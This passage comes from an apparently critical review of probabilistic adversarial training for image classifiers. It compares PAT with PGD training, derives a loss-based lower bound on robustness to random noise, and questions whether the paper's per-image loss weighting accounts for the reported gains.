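| PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

PGD training raises probabilistic robustness at the higher noise level from 16% under standard training to 77%. PAT adds another 3.6 points but loses 13.3 points of accuracy under PGD attack compared with PGD training. Ordinary accuracy hardly changes between the two.

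(Several of the noise figures are higher than the accuracy on unmodified images, so they must leave out images that the network already misclassifies. Counting those as failures gives about 15% for standard training, 63% for PGD training and 66% for PAT at the higher noise level.)

PAT rests on a lower bound for probabilistic robustness. The paper writes it in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but the terms cancel to leave a simple inequality. Whenever a network misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. Hence

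probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (average loss under random noise) / ln 2

If the average loss under random noise is 0.1, the classifier gets at least 86% of noisy images right. Training on noisy images can raise this bound, but Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir cite earlier work in which classifiers trained this way had almost no robustness to attacks.

PAT instead looks for damaging changes by taking gradient steps and adding random noise at each one. It then weights each image in the batch in proportion to exp(−β × loss), so images with higher loss count for less. These weights reportedly account for part of the gain. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, removing them lowered probabilistic robustness at the higher noise level from 67.12% to 63.98%.

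That explanation is doubtful if β is 0.001, the value the paper gives as an example. An image with a loss of 5 would then get a weight only 0.5% smaller than one with a loss of zero, which is almost the same as no weighting. The three-point difference could be chance variation between training runs, and the noisy search for damaging changes may account for most of what PAT achieves. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds would help settle this.
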